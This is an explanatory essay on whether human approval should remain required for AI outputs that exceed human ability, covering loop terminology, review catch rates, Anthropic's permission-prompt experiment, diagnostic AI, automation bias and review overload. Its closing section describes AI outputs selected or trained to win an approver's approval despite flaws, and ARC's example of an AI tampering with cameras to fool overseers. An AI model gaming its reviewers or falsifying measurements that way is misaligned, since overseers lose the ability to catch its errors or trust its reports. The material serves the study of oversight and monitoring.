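# Should Human Sign-Off Remain Required for Superhuman AI Outputs?

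## What human sign-off is and what superhuman AI changes

Human sign-off is the approval that a person, the approver, must give before anyone uses the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system or the system carries out an action. For example, a radiologist may have to confirm an AI-written scan report before it enters the patient's file. A programmer may have to give permission before a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, deletes a folder. Both approvers could probably have done the work themselves, only more slowly. Whether sign-off should remain compulsory is now in question because AI systems also produce superhuman outputs, which are answers, plans, designs and actions that the approver could not have produced and may be unable to evaluate unaided.

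Some supervision during operation is hard to avoid. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that testing before release leaves gaps, because an agent works flexibly across many settings and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions it might take. This is a reason to watch the system while it runs, but it does not yet show that a person must approve each step.

### In, on and over the loop

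Engineers and lawyers loosely describe human oversight as being "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two with a causal test based on what happens if the human does nothing. If no output can take effect, the human is in the loop. If the system carries on by default and the human can stop, change or override it, the human is on the loop. An older scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, places the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The two screens may look much alike, but if the human doesn't respond, only the level 6 system acts.

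A person over the loop sets goals, limits or permissions before the system runs and revises them later, without reviewing individual decisions. Baum and Laux treat this as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop. They note that someone reviewing a decision asks whether it was acceptable, while someone setting limits asks whether "the space of permissible decisions" is narrow enough. A driver can hold all three positions in the same car. She is in the loop if the car needs her confirmation to change lanes, on the loop if it picks its own route and she can overrule it, and over the loop if she adjusts how readily it brakes in an emergency, since the braking happens too fast for her to intervene.

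Sign-off is a gate. Baum and Laux count any mandatory endorsement as a gate, however routine it has become, so an observer cannot infer the quality of judgement from the gate's existence. They add that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without genuine judgement, is in the loop but provides no oversight. Such approval is shallow review, which here means approval given without understanding enough of the output to judge it on its merits. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes systems in which the human is present to tick a box and the design leaves no room for independent judgement. Even a conscientious approver can give shallow review if she cannot understand the output.

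### Three things sign-off can do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons why a regulator might want a person involved in an automated decision, including slowing the process down and preserving someone's job. Not all nine concern accuracy, and some regulators may knowingly accept worse performance for the sake of other values. Arguments about sign-off rely mostly on three of the nine.

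Human sign-off can catch bad outputs. Some are plainly wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds with no person involved. Auditors later put its error rate at 93 percent, compared with 44 percent when a human had reviewed the accusation. Other outputs are right in general but wrong for the case at hand. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming a blood transfusion is available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one.

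Sign-off can also give a decision legitimacy, meaning that someone with the right to make it has done so and it binds the people it affects, whether or not it is the best decision. A prisoner who is refused parole may want reasons from somebody entitled to refuse it, so that he can accept or contest them. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which the perceived legitimacy of legal decisions fell as AI's part in them grew. Perceived legitimacy is only evidence of what people think, though, and they warn that a human approver could raise it while offering only an after-the-fact rationalisation.

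Finally, sign-off can establish who is accountable for the outcome. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), an essay on governing algorithms, treats this as a separate benefit from having an operator who can spot and correct misbehaviour. The public can trust that somebody will bear the consequences of a mistake, which gives that person a reason to prevent it.

An argument against one of these functions does not necessarily apply to the others. If trials showed that approvers of some kind of output did no better than chance at stopping bad ones, sign-off would be useless as a filter, but it might still confer authority. A constitutional monarch's assent makes a bill law even though the monarch does not check the drafting. Similarly, if a company promised to pay for all harm its AI system causes, that would settle who pays without any approver, but it would leave open whether an approver would have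 prevented some of the harm.

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that in socially sensitive tasks, nobody can add accountability and participation to a decision after a machine has generated it, so a person must make the decision, with the AI as analytical support. If that is right, sign-off doesn't make a machine-generated decision in these tasks legitimate, even when the approver is fully competent, though the approver may still catch errors.

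The functions of catching errors and assigning responsibility are connected in one respect. Crootof and colleagues allow that a person may legitimately bear responsibility if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. An approver who cannot judge the output fails that condition, so whatever undermines her ability to catch errors also weakens the case for blaming her. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. But evidence that reviewers miss errors weakens the case for blame only when combined with a premise about fairness.

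### Finding an answer and checking it

The capability gap is how far the AI's ability on a task exceeds the approver's. It belongs to a pairing of task and person, so one output can be superhuman for a civil servant and routine for a specialist. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a broader relative of it, the capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

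Here C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The formula is shorthand, since neither quantity has an agreed measure. According to the same source, a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still be more than sufficient. Something similar holds for a single approver, as two contrasting outputs show.

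The first example is the factorisation of a large number, which means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896. This 270-digit number comes from a set of challenges built on the mathematics behind a common encryption method. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for thirty years. The researcher's announcement, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), gives the two factors, each 135 digits long. Anyone can multiply them on an ordinary computer and compare the product with the original number in well under a second, without understanding the search or trusting Claude or Weis.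 Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* says that the hard problems underlying cryptography generally take enormous computation to solve, but their solutions are easy to confirm.

This asymmetry is the subject of the P versus NP problem in computer science, which is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026). It was still unsolved in late November 2026, although *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished results. Sign-off does not depend on the answer, because a fast way to factor large numbers, for example, would not make it any harder to check the factors by multiplying them.

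Suppose an AI system gives a finance ministry a ten-year economic plan that covers taxes, public investment, schooling and trade. No calculation can show whether the plan is good. Its results arrive over a decade, mixed with the effects of wars, harvests and elections, and nobody can observe how the country would have done under a rival plan. The plan also trades some goals against others, such as growth against security, so a reviewer cannot grade it until somebody decides what counts as success. A clerk can confirm that the budget adds up, and an economist can look up the cited statistics, but a plan can pass all these checks and still be bad.

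*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that this difficulty is built into general-purpose AI. When a system automates a person's analysis, meaningful verification means repeating that analysis, so the system saves no work. The argument is sound for the economic plan, and a superhuman plan makes verification even harder because the ministry's economists could not reproduce the analysis however long they worked. But the argument does not hold for all general-purpose AI. Claude is a general-purpose system, and people can verify its factors without repeating 30 GPU-years of work.

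Many outputs fall between these extremes. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, settling a decades-old question about the distribution of prime numbers. The original proof was eight pages long, and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green shortened it to five. An expert can check it in a few hours, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news report. A university administrator could not check it in a year. So superhuman ability does not by itself make review impossible. Review fails when the approver cannot check the output with the help available.

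An easy check may also leave out part of what the approver has to decide. Multiplying two factors together proves that they are correct, but not that anyone should publish them. If the number protected a hospital's records, publishing the correct factors would put those records at risk.

### What an approver needs

Review is real when the approver would have refused the output had it been bad. For that she needs five things:

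1. evidence about the output and how it came about;
2. enough time to examine that evidence;
3. the competence to judge it;
4. the authority to refuse;
5. an alternative to fall back on after refusing.

The first four match the conditions that Crootof and colleagues set for fair responsibility. The fifth matters because, as Gaube and colleagues observe, catching errors is effective only if workable interventions are available. A doctor can reject an AI system's treatment plan because she can prescribe the standard one. A power grid operator with only one schedule available may cause a blackout by rejecting it, so he will probably sign off on it.

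The capability gap most directly undermines the approver's competence, but only where outputs are hard to check. She can check the factorisation by multiplying, but judging the economic plan takes an understanding she lacks by definition. People have long lived with smaller gaps. Patients consent to surgery they could not perform, and ministers approve dams they could not design, but they can ask another surgeon or engineer. Once an output exceeds the ability of every human expert, no person can give an equally expert second opinion.

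Approvers will usually still have evidence, and may have far too much of it, since a system that can write a plan can also write four hundred pages defending it. But they lose their independence if they can follow the plan only through the AI's own explanation. According to Baum and Laux, effective oversight requires a judgement at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny.

Reviewers' limited time is a separate problem, which comes from the speed and volume of an AI's output rather than its intelligence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's case that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its overseers, notes that AI output may exceed realistic human capacity for review. Another AI could do the checks, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) objects that somebody must then verify the delegated check, and that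 the chain ends with a human reviewer whose hours are limited. This objection assumes that a person must stay accountable for each result, and someone who rejects that assumption can end the chain earlier.

The gap does not remove the authority to refuse, because an institution can write that right into its rules however capable the AI is. But an approver without competence has no good grounds for using it. Alternatives disappear more slowly than competence. A ministry that still employs its own planners can refuse the AI's plan and adopt theirs. If it lets them go, refusing means keeping the old policy, and the better the AI's plans usually are, the more the ministry loses with each refusal.

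### The positions

Defenders of human final authority would require sign-off on important decisions even when the approver cannot fully judge the output. Others would have people approve an AI system's goals and limits and let the system choose the means. A third group would shift the checking to AI monitors that review and block other systems' outputs, adversarial critics that argue to a judge that an output is flawed, and automated methods such as machine-checked proofs.

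Another option is to limit the gap itself by not building or using systems whose outputs no available reviewer can check. Manheim and Homewood cite a related argument by Mitchell and colleagues from 2025, that nobody should ever build fully autonomous general systems. That proposal restricts independence from people, so it would seem to allow a system far beyond human ability that only answered questions. A limit on the gap would have to work task by task. It could allow AI to factor large numbers, because the answers are trivial to check, but hold back the ten-year plan until someone finds a way to review it. The ministry would then go without the plan, even if it was good.

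## How human review changes error rates

When an approver's job is to catch errors, two rates describe how well sign-off works: the catch rate, which is the share of bad outputs she stops, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of good outputs she stops. Both are needed because an approver can catch every bad output by refusing everything, or avoid all false alarms by approving everything. If she refuses good and bad outputs equally often, she is no better than chance at telling them apart.

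### A test with one dangerous command

Catch rates are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody has a full list of the bad outputs. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a bad output and watching what the approver does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes such an experiment with the company's coding agent. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

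The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's classifier, an AI monitor that can block a command before it runs, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

These commands were not superhuman outputs. A professional tester could presumably have recognised most of them as dangerous by reading carefully, so the low catch rate looks like a failure of attention. An approver reviewing an output beyond her understanding has the same trouble paying attention and also lacks the competence to judge it.

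The testers were not working on their own projects, though, and someone whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic also sells the product, and the choice of commands may have suited its classifier, which targets the irreversible and destructive actions that a "clearly dangerous" command is likely to involve. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for the classifier on the harmless commands in those sessions, so the experiment shows which filter caught more dangerous commands but not how much good work each would have stopped.

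Data from real projects suggest the same thing but have other weaknesses. Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, but most commands are safe, so a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they check. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have either switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer. Without an automated check, many users may therefore have almost no check in practice.

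Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Unlike the testers, these users were doing their own work. But they also chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from who chooses manual approval and for which tasks.

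### What people added to the classifier

A poor filter can still be useful behind a good one if it catches what the good one misses. The published figures are enough to test this. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
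| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the human reviewer or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The classifier alone stopped 89.0 percent, so human sign-off would have added about 0.6 percentage points.

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands that it caught. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, matching their overall catch rate of 13.6 percent. With only six catches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 11 percent. Even so, the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, perhaps because they looked more like routine work. A second check helps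 most when it misses different cases from the first, so this overlap reduced the benefit of adding human review.

### The cost of a weak veto

An approver's refusals also fall on good outputs. Let q be the share of outputs that are good, h the approver's catch rate (the h stands for "hit") and f her false alarm rate. A share 1−q of the outputs is bad, and she stops a fraction h of those, so the bad outputs she rejects make up (1−q)h of the total. By the same reasoning, the good outputs she rejects make up qf. The probability that an output is bad, given that she has rejected it, is the first amount divided by the sum of both:

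P(bad | rejected) = (1−q)h / [(1−q)h + qf]

Suppose that 99 percent of an agent's commands are good, and that an approver stops 13.6 percent of the bad ones, as in the experiment, and 3 percent of the good ones. The 3 percent is the share of all prompts that ordinary users refuse, which approximates the false alarm rate here because nearly all prompts would concern good commands. Out of 100,000 commands, the approver stops 136 of the 1,000 bad ones and 2,970 of the 99,000 good ones. She blocks about 22 good commands for every bad one, so only about 4 percent of her refusals are correct. Leaving aside the time she spends, her review does more good than harm only if letting a bad command through does more than about 22 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

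These inputs come from different groups of people, and the 99 percent is a guess, so the result does not estimate how Claude Code's users perform. The formula is more useful for showing how the result changes when one input changes. The false alarm rate is 3 percent in every row below.

| Share of outputs that are good | Catch rate | Chance that a rejected output is bad | Good outputs stopped per bad one |
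|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.6% | 33% | 2 |
| 99% | 13.6% | 4.4% | 22 |
| 99.9% | 13.6% | 0.5% | 220 |
| 99% | 5% | 1.7% | 59 |

The first three rows describe the same approver working with an increasingly reliable AI. Her skill stays the same, but her vetoes become much more likely to be mistakes because there are fewer bad outputs to find. The last row uses the catch rate of a tester late in a long session. In that row, 1 percent of all outputs are bad, and an output she refuses still has only a 1.7 percent chance of being bad. This assumes that she still refuses 3 percent of good commands when tired. If fatigue makes her approve everything more readily, she will also raise fewer false alarms, and the ratio may be lower than 59.

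Refusing a harmless command often does little damage, since the agent may find another route and the programmer loses only a minute. Some of these refusals are not errors, because users also refuse commands when they have changed their minds about the task. Deleting a company's production database does far more damage than wasting 22 minutes, so even this weak approver could be worth having if such destructive commands were at all common.

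When a single failure can do enormous harm, an even weaker filter may be worth having. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two examples, neither involving AI, in which ordinary controls let through a single change that caused severe harm. In August 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

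Suppose that one deployment in a million would cause a loss like Knight Capital's $460 million, and that the approver would catch only 5 percent of these. Each review then prevents an expected loss of $460 million × 0.000001 × 0.05, or $23. If she also wrongly stops 3 percent of good deployments, at a cost of $100 each, the net benefit falls by $3 to $20, so even this weak review would be worth paying for if it took only a few minutes. Anthropic is making the classifier the default for most of its users, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

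However, this calculation compares a weak filter with no filter. If the classifier is already in place, the approver's benefit is only the additional harms she stops. If 99 percent of commands are good, the 1,053 dangerous ones would come with about 104,000 good ones. An approver who refused 3 percent of the good commands would stop about 3,100 of them to catch six more dangerous ones, or more than 500 for each additional catch. The true ratio would be somewhat lower, because the classifier would have blocked some of those good commands anyway. Preventing a loss on the scale of Knight Capital's could still justify this, but the firm should first ask whether a second automated check would provide more safety for the same money.

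### Doctors and diagnostic AI

A doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis usually has to supply her own, because the patient still needs one, whereas a command that a reviewer rejects just doesn't run. How often the doctor's own diagnosis is right therefore matters as much as how often she spots the AI's errors.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions about a patient's history, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as the answers come in. It uses what Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes as a simulated panel of clinical experts. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the expected diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for general physicians. On more typical emergency department cases, the scores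 were 80 percent and 47 percent.

In an earlier round of this work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the benchmark, and Microsoft reported that the AI scored 85.5 percent and 21 physicians scored 20 percent. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) pointed out that the sample was small and that the physicians had limited access to textbooks and could not consult colleagues as they ordinarily would. The 2026 results address part of this criticism. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. Even with references, they scored less than half as high as the AI. The comparison did not include specialist teams, and simulated cases cannot show whether patients would have fared better. Microsoft plans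 a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

The lead was smaller in a test that included real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel gave an OpenAI model the records of patients the hospital had already treated, and graded its diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases and the physicians in 55 percent.

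Suppose the physicians in Microsoft's comparison could overrule the AI, and assume for illustration that their mistakes are independent of the AI's. On the hard cases, the AI would be right and the doctor wrong 53 percent of the time (0.83 × 0.64), and the doctor would be right and the AI wrong 6 percent of the time (0.17 × 0.36). Accuracy would fall from 83 percent to 36 if the doctor always insisted on her own diagnosis, and rise to 89 if she always knew which of the two was right. To improve on the AI's accuracy, she would have to be about nine times as likely to overrule the AI when only she was right as when only the AI was right. On the typical cases, she would have to be about four and a half times as likely.

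Assuming independence probably overstates how many of the AI's errors the doctor would catch, since a confusing case is likely to mislead both. But the calculation also underrates her, because the benchmark tested whether physicians could find a diagnosis, while an approver only has to check one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to confirm it with a blood test once the AI has named it. Trials in which people see the AI's answer before deciding are therefore better evidence of her catch rate than her benchmark score of 36 percent.

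### When people decide with an AI's help

The best-known summary of such trials, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, nearly all before today's AI systems existed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, notes that the combination beat both when people outperformed the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The losses were in tasks that called for a decision, while tasks that called for creating content showed gains.

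*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from this literature in which the person alone was 55 percent accurate, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Together they were 14 percentage points more accurate than the person alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. The comparison with the AI alone is the relevant one when an organisation decides whether to keep sign-off, because the alternative is to let the AI act without it.

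The newer evidence is consistent with the older result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor from the same research group, covers 1,955 results. It expresses each as a standardised difference, g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone by g = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 70 percent of unaided people. But only 171 of the results came from studies that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by g = 0.35, compared with 0.23 in 2024. The confidence intervals for both comparisons exclude zero.

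The results varied widely. Differences between tasks and working arrangements, rather than chance, account for over 90 percent of the variation, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or office. Some combinations of human and AI do better than either alone, but there is little reason to expect this for superhuman outputs. The AI is stronger there by definition, and human involvement has tended to lower accuracy when the AI is stronger. By contrast, human review helped a great deal in Michigan's MIDAS program because the program was so bad, making far more false accusations without review.

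Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. More experienced radiologists were affected less, but their accuracy still fell. These specialists could read mammograms themselves, but many deferred to the wrong suggestions, so the capability gap cannot explain the fall.

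Reviewers can even perform worse when the AI is better. The same source describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who received high-quality AI assessments read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters who received deliberately imperfect ones. This fits the fall in the testers' catch rate over a long session, since in both cases people relax after the machine has been right many times in a row. An organisation therefore cannot assume that an approver's catch rate measured with one model will hold for the next.

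People also make the opposite mistake. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, they gave too little weight to correct AI advice. Automation bias lowers the filter's catch rate, and undue scepticism raises its false alarm rate. Telling approvers to trust the AI less would therefore not necessarily help, because they might refuse more good and bad outputs alike without getting better at telling them apart.

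### More to review and less practice

All of this concerns one approver reviewing one output at a time, but in a workplace AI also changes how many outputs there are to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged. The company reached the target after ten months. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

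The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that received a written comment from a person, taken as a sign of substantive review, fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, but because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds and the number without one roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approving twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers had not become lazy. Each seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, which did not grow with the workload.

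As human review declined, the share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Much of the lost human review may have caught few problems, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer did. The damage may also not have surfaced yet, since He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Their study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI. It is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality when human review declines, but it cannot establish which of these explanations is right.

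Other developers describe the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey, connects the growing review load with fatigue and with shallow or skipped reviews. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code, while others insist that a person must remain accountable at every step. Many of the surveyed developers fall between these positions and use AI to explain changes or pick out the parts that most need their attention.

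Rest relieves fatigue but may not restore lost skills. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are on the rare occasions when they must step in. An approver who no longer writes code gradually gets worse at recognising bad code. The studies the paper reviews report weaker vigilance, less critical thinking and fading skills among people who rely on automation for long periods. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests.

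People may adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge the results of search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent carries out a chain of actions while the user tries to follow along. This difference makes adapting harder but doesn't rule it out. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, so nobody yet knows how quickly or how much approvers of AI agents lose skill. If the loss is large, the capability gap will widen both because the AI improves and because the approver gets worse.

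### Can careful review still save time?

Relins and Birks argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that checking an AI's analysis means repeating it. If they are right, responding to these failures by telling approvers to review carefully would use up the time that the AI was meant to save. They see no such conflict with narrow police software, which might give an officer a risk score with a known error rate. The officer adds facts about the person that the tool lacks, without checking its calculation. That division of labour disappears when a general-purpose model writes the whole assessment.

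Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think that better design can restore much of the effectiveness that human review has lost. They propose keeping approvers attentive through compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and batches of related actions instead of dozens of separate prompts. They also propose ways to maintain approvers' skills, such as regular practice without AI. Approvers would be separated from anyone who benefits from an approval, and would no longer be rewarded for how many requests they process.

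Not all of these measures save time. One proposal is for the approver to record her own decision before she sees the AI's. This should reduce automation bias, because she can compare the two. But to reach her own decision, she has to do the analysis herself, which is the duplication that Relins and Birks describe. Practising without AI also takes hours out of the week. There is some evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much, so a company's staff may work around the safeguards.

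The more promising proposals reserve careful review for fewer outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking an assessment properly takes as long as writing one, and that an automatic check sends a tenth of the assessments to a person. The organisation then keeps nine-tenths of the time it saved. If that tenth contains 60 percent of the bad assessments, and a rested, practised reviewer stops 80 percent of those she sees, 48 percent of all bad assessments are stopped. That is over three times the testers' rate in Anthropic's experiment. The result depends heavily on how well the automatic check chooses. If it chose at random, the same reviewer would stop only 8 percent. But the example shows that Relins and Birks's trade-off applies to each output that a person reviews, and an organisation need not have a person review them all. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide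 in advance which changes may go through without human review.

Better explanations from the AI are a less certain remedy. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that tools should show more of what an agent is doing, but they point out that users seldom study the details and that an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. A fluent explanation can do this even when it is honest, and outputs that mislead on purpose are a further problem. A tool that lets the approver test the output, by running the code or looking up a cited record, provides evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's explanation.

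To check whether its remedies work, an organisation can also plant known errors, or canaries, in the stream of outputs and count how many the approver stops, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend. Anthropic's experiment planted one error per tester. With a hundred canaries, an organisation could measure a catch rate of 13.6 percent to within about seven percentage points, enough to tell a shallow reviewer from a careful one. If an approver's catch rate fell, the organisation could give them a break or retrain them before a real error got through.

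Breaks and practice can restore abilities the approver has or once had, but they cannot enable her to judge an output that no human expert could judge, such as the finance ministry's ten-year economic plan. Canaries, or planted errors, have the same limit, because somebody must know that a planted error is an error. A high score shows that the ministry's reviewers can catch the mistakes their colleagues know how to plant, but it is poor evidence that they would catch a mistake only the AI could recognise.

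## Outputs shaped to win approval

The catch rates measured so far come from ordinary errors, such as a planted command or a mistaken diagnosis, that nobody had selected for their ability to get past a reviewer. If developers train an AI on the approver's decisions, or the AI searches for whatever she will accept, the errors that reach her are increasingly the ones she misses. Her catch rate on ordinary errors then overstates how well she catches the AI's errors.

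### How selection wears out a filter

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports. Of these, 700 are sound, 290 have flaws that the approver usually notices, and 10 have flaws but are very convincing. She approves 90 percent of the sound reports and rejects the rest because they are clumsy or unwelcome. She also approves 20 percent of the reports with noticeable flaws and 99 percent of the convincing flawed ones, so she catches about 77 percent of all flawed reports.

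Suppose the developers train the AI to produce the same mixture of reports as the ones she approved, and repeat this with each new batch. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of report by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. The ratio of convincing but flawed reports to sound ones therefore grows by a factor of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 each round.

| Rounds of training | Sound | Plainly flawed | Flawed but convincing | Approval rate | Catch rate |
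|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 70% | 77% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 84% | 68% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 90% | 5% |
| 20 | 91.2% | 0% | 8.8% | 91% | 1% |
| 40 | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 94% | 1% |

The training improves the reports at first, and after four rounds nearly 98 percent are sound. The approver's catch rate has fallen sharply by then, but only because the flaws she can see have almost disappeared. Further training makes the reports worse, and by round 40 about two-fifths are flawed. Yet she approves more reports than ever, so a manager who tracked only the approval rate would see steady improvement.

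This result depends on the approver liking convincing flawed reports slightly more than sound ones. If she approved 99 percent of the sound reports and 90 percent of the convincing flawed ones, the same process would gradually remove the flawed ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that an imperfect score need not cause a decline. A score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks them correctly. The danger comes from errors that favour bad outputs, which a human approver could easily make, for example by preferring a confident report to one that admits uncertainty.

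Researchers call the harmful stage overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime where raising the measured reward lowers the true one. The paper describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges. As training increased the distance K between the AI's outputs and their starting point, the gold model's score first rose roughly in line with √K and then fell.

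An AI can also select for approval without further training. It could write 100 drafts and submit the one it predicts the approver will like best. If 1 percent of drafts are flawed but convincing, the chance of at least one among the 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If she likes those best, nearly two-thirds of submissions will have flaws she almost never catches. A more capable AI can search through more drafts and predict her reactions better.

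Testing the approver on ordinary outputs would not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The least acceptable one scores highest but makes up only 2 percent of what the system originally produces. The score ranks the other two correctly. Tests with planted errors would also miss the problem unless someone chooses the errors for being convincing.

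### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

An approver might look only at the facts in a report to avoid being swayed by its style. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described how this could fail in its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in December 2021. In the scenario it describes, an AI predicts what cameras will show after different sequences of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted result looks best.

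Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond in a vault. Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still appears on screen after a thief has taken it. Both look good to the approver. But the AI may have had to represent the tampering internally to predict the video, and ARC wants to bring out this latent knowledge. A finance ministry would face the same problem if the AI that wrote its economic plan also compiled the unemployment figures, because the plan could appear to succeed by changing how the AI counts the unemployed.

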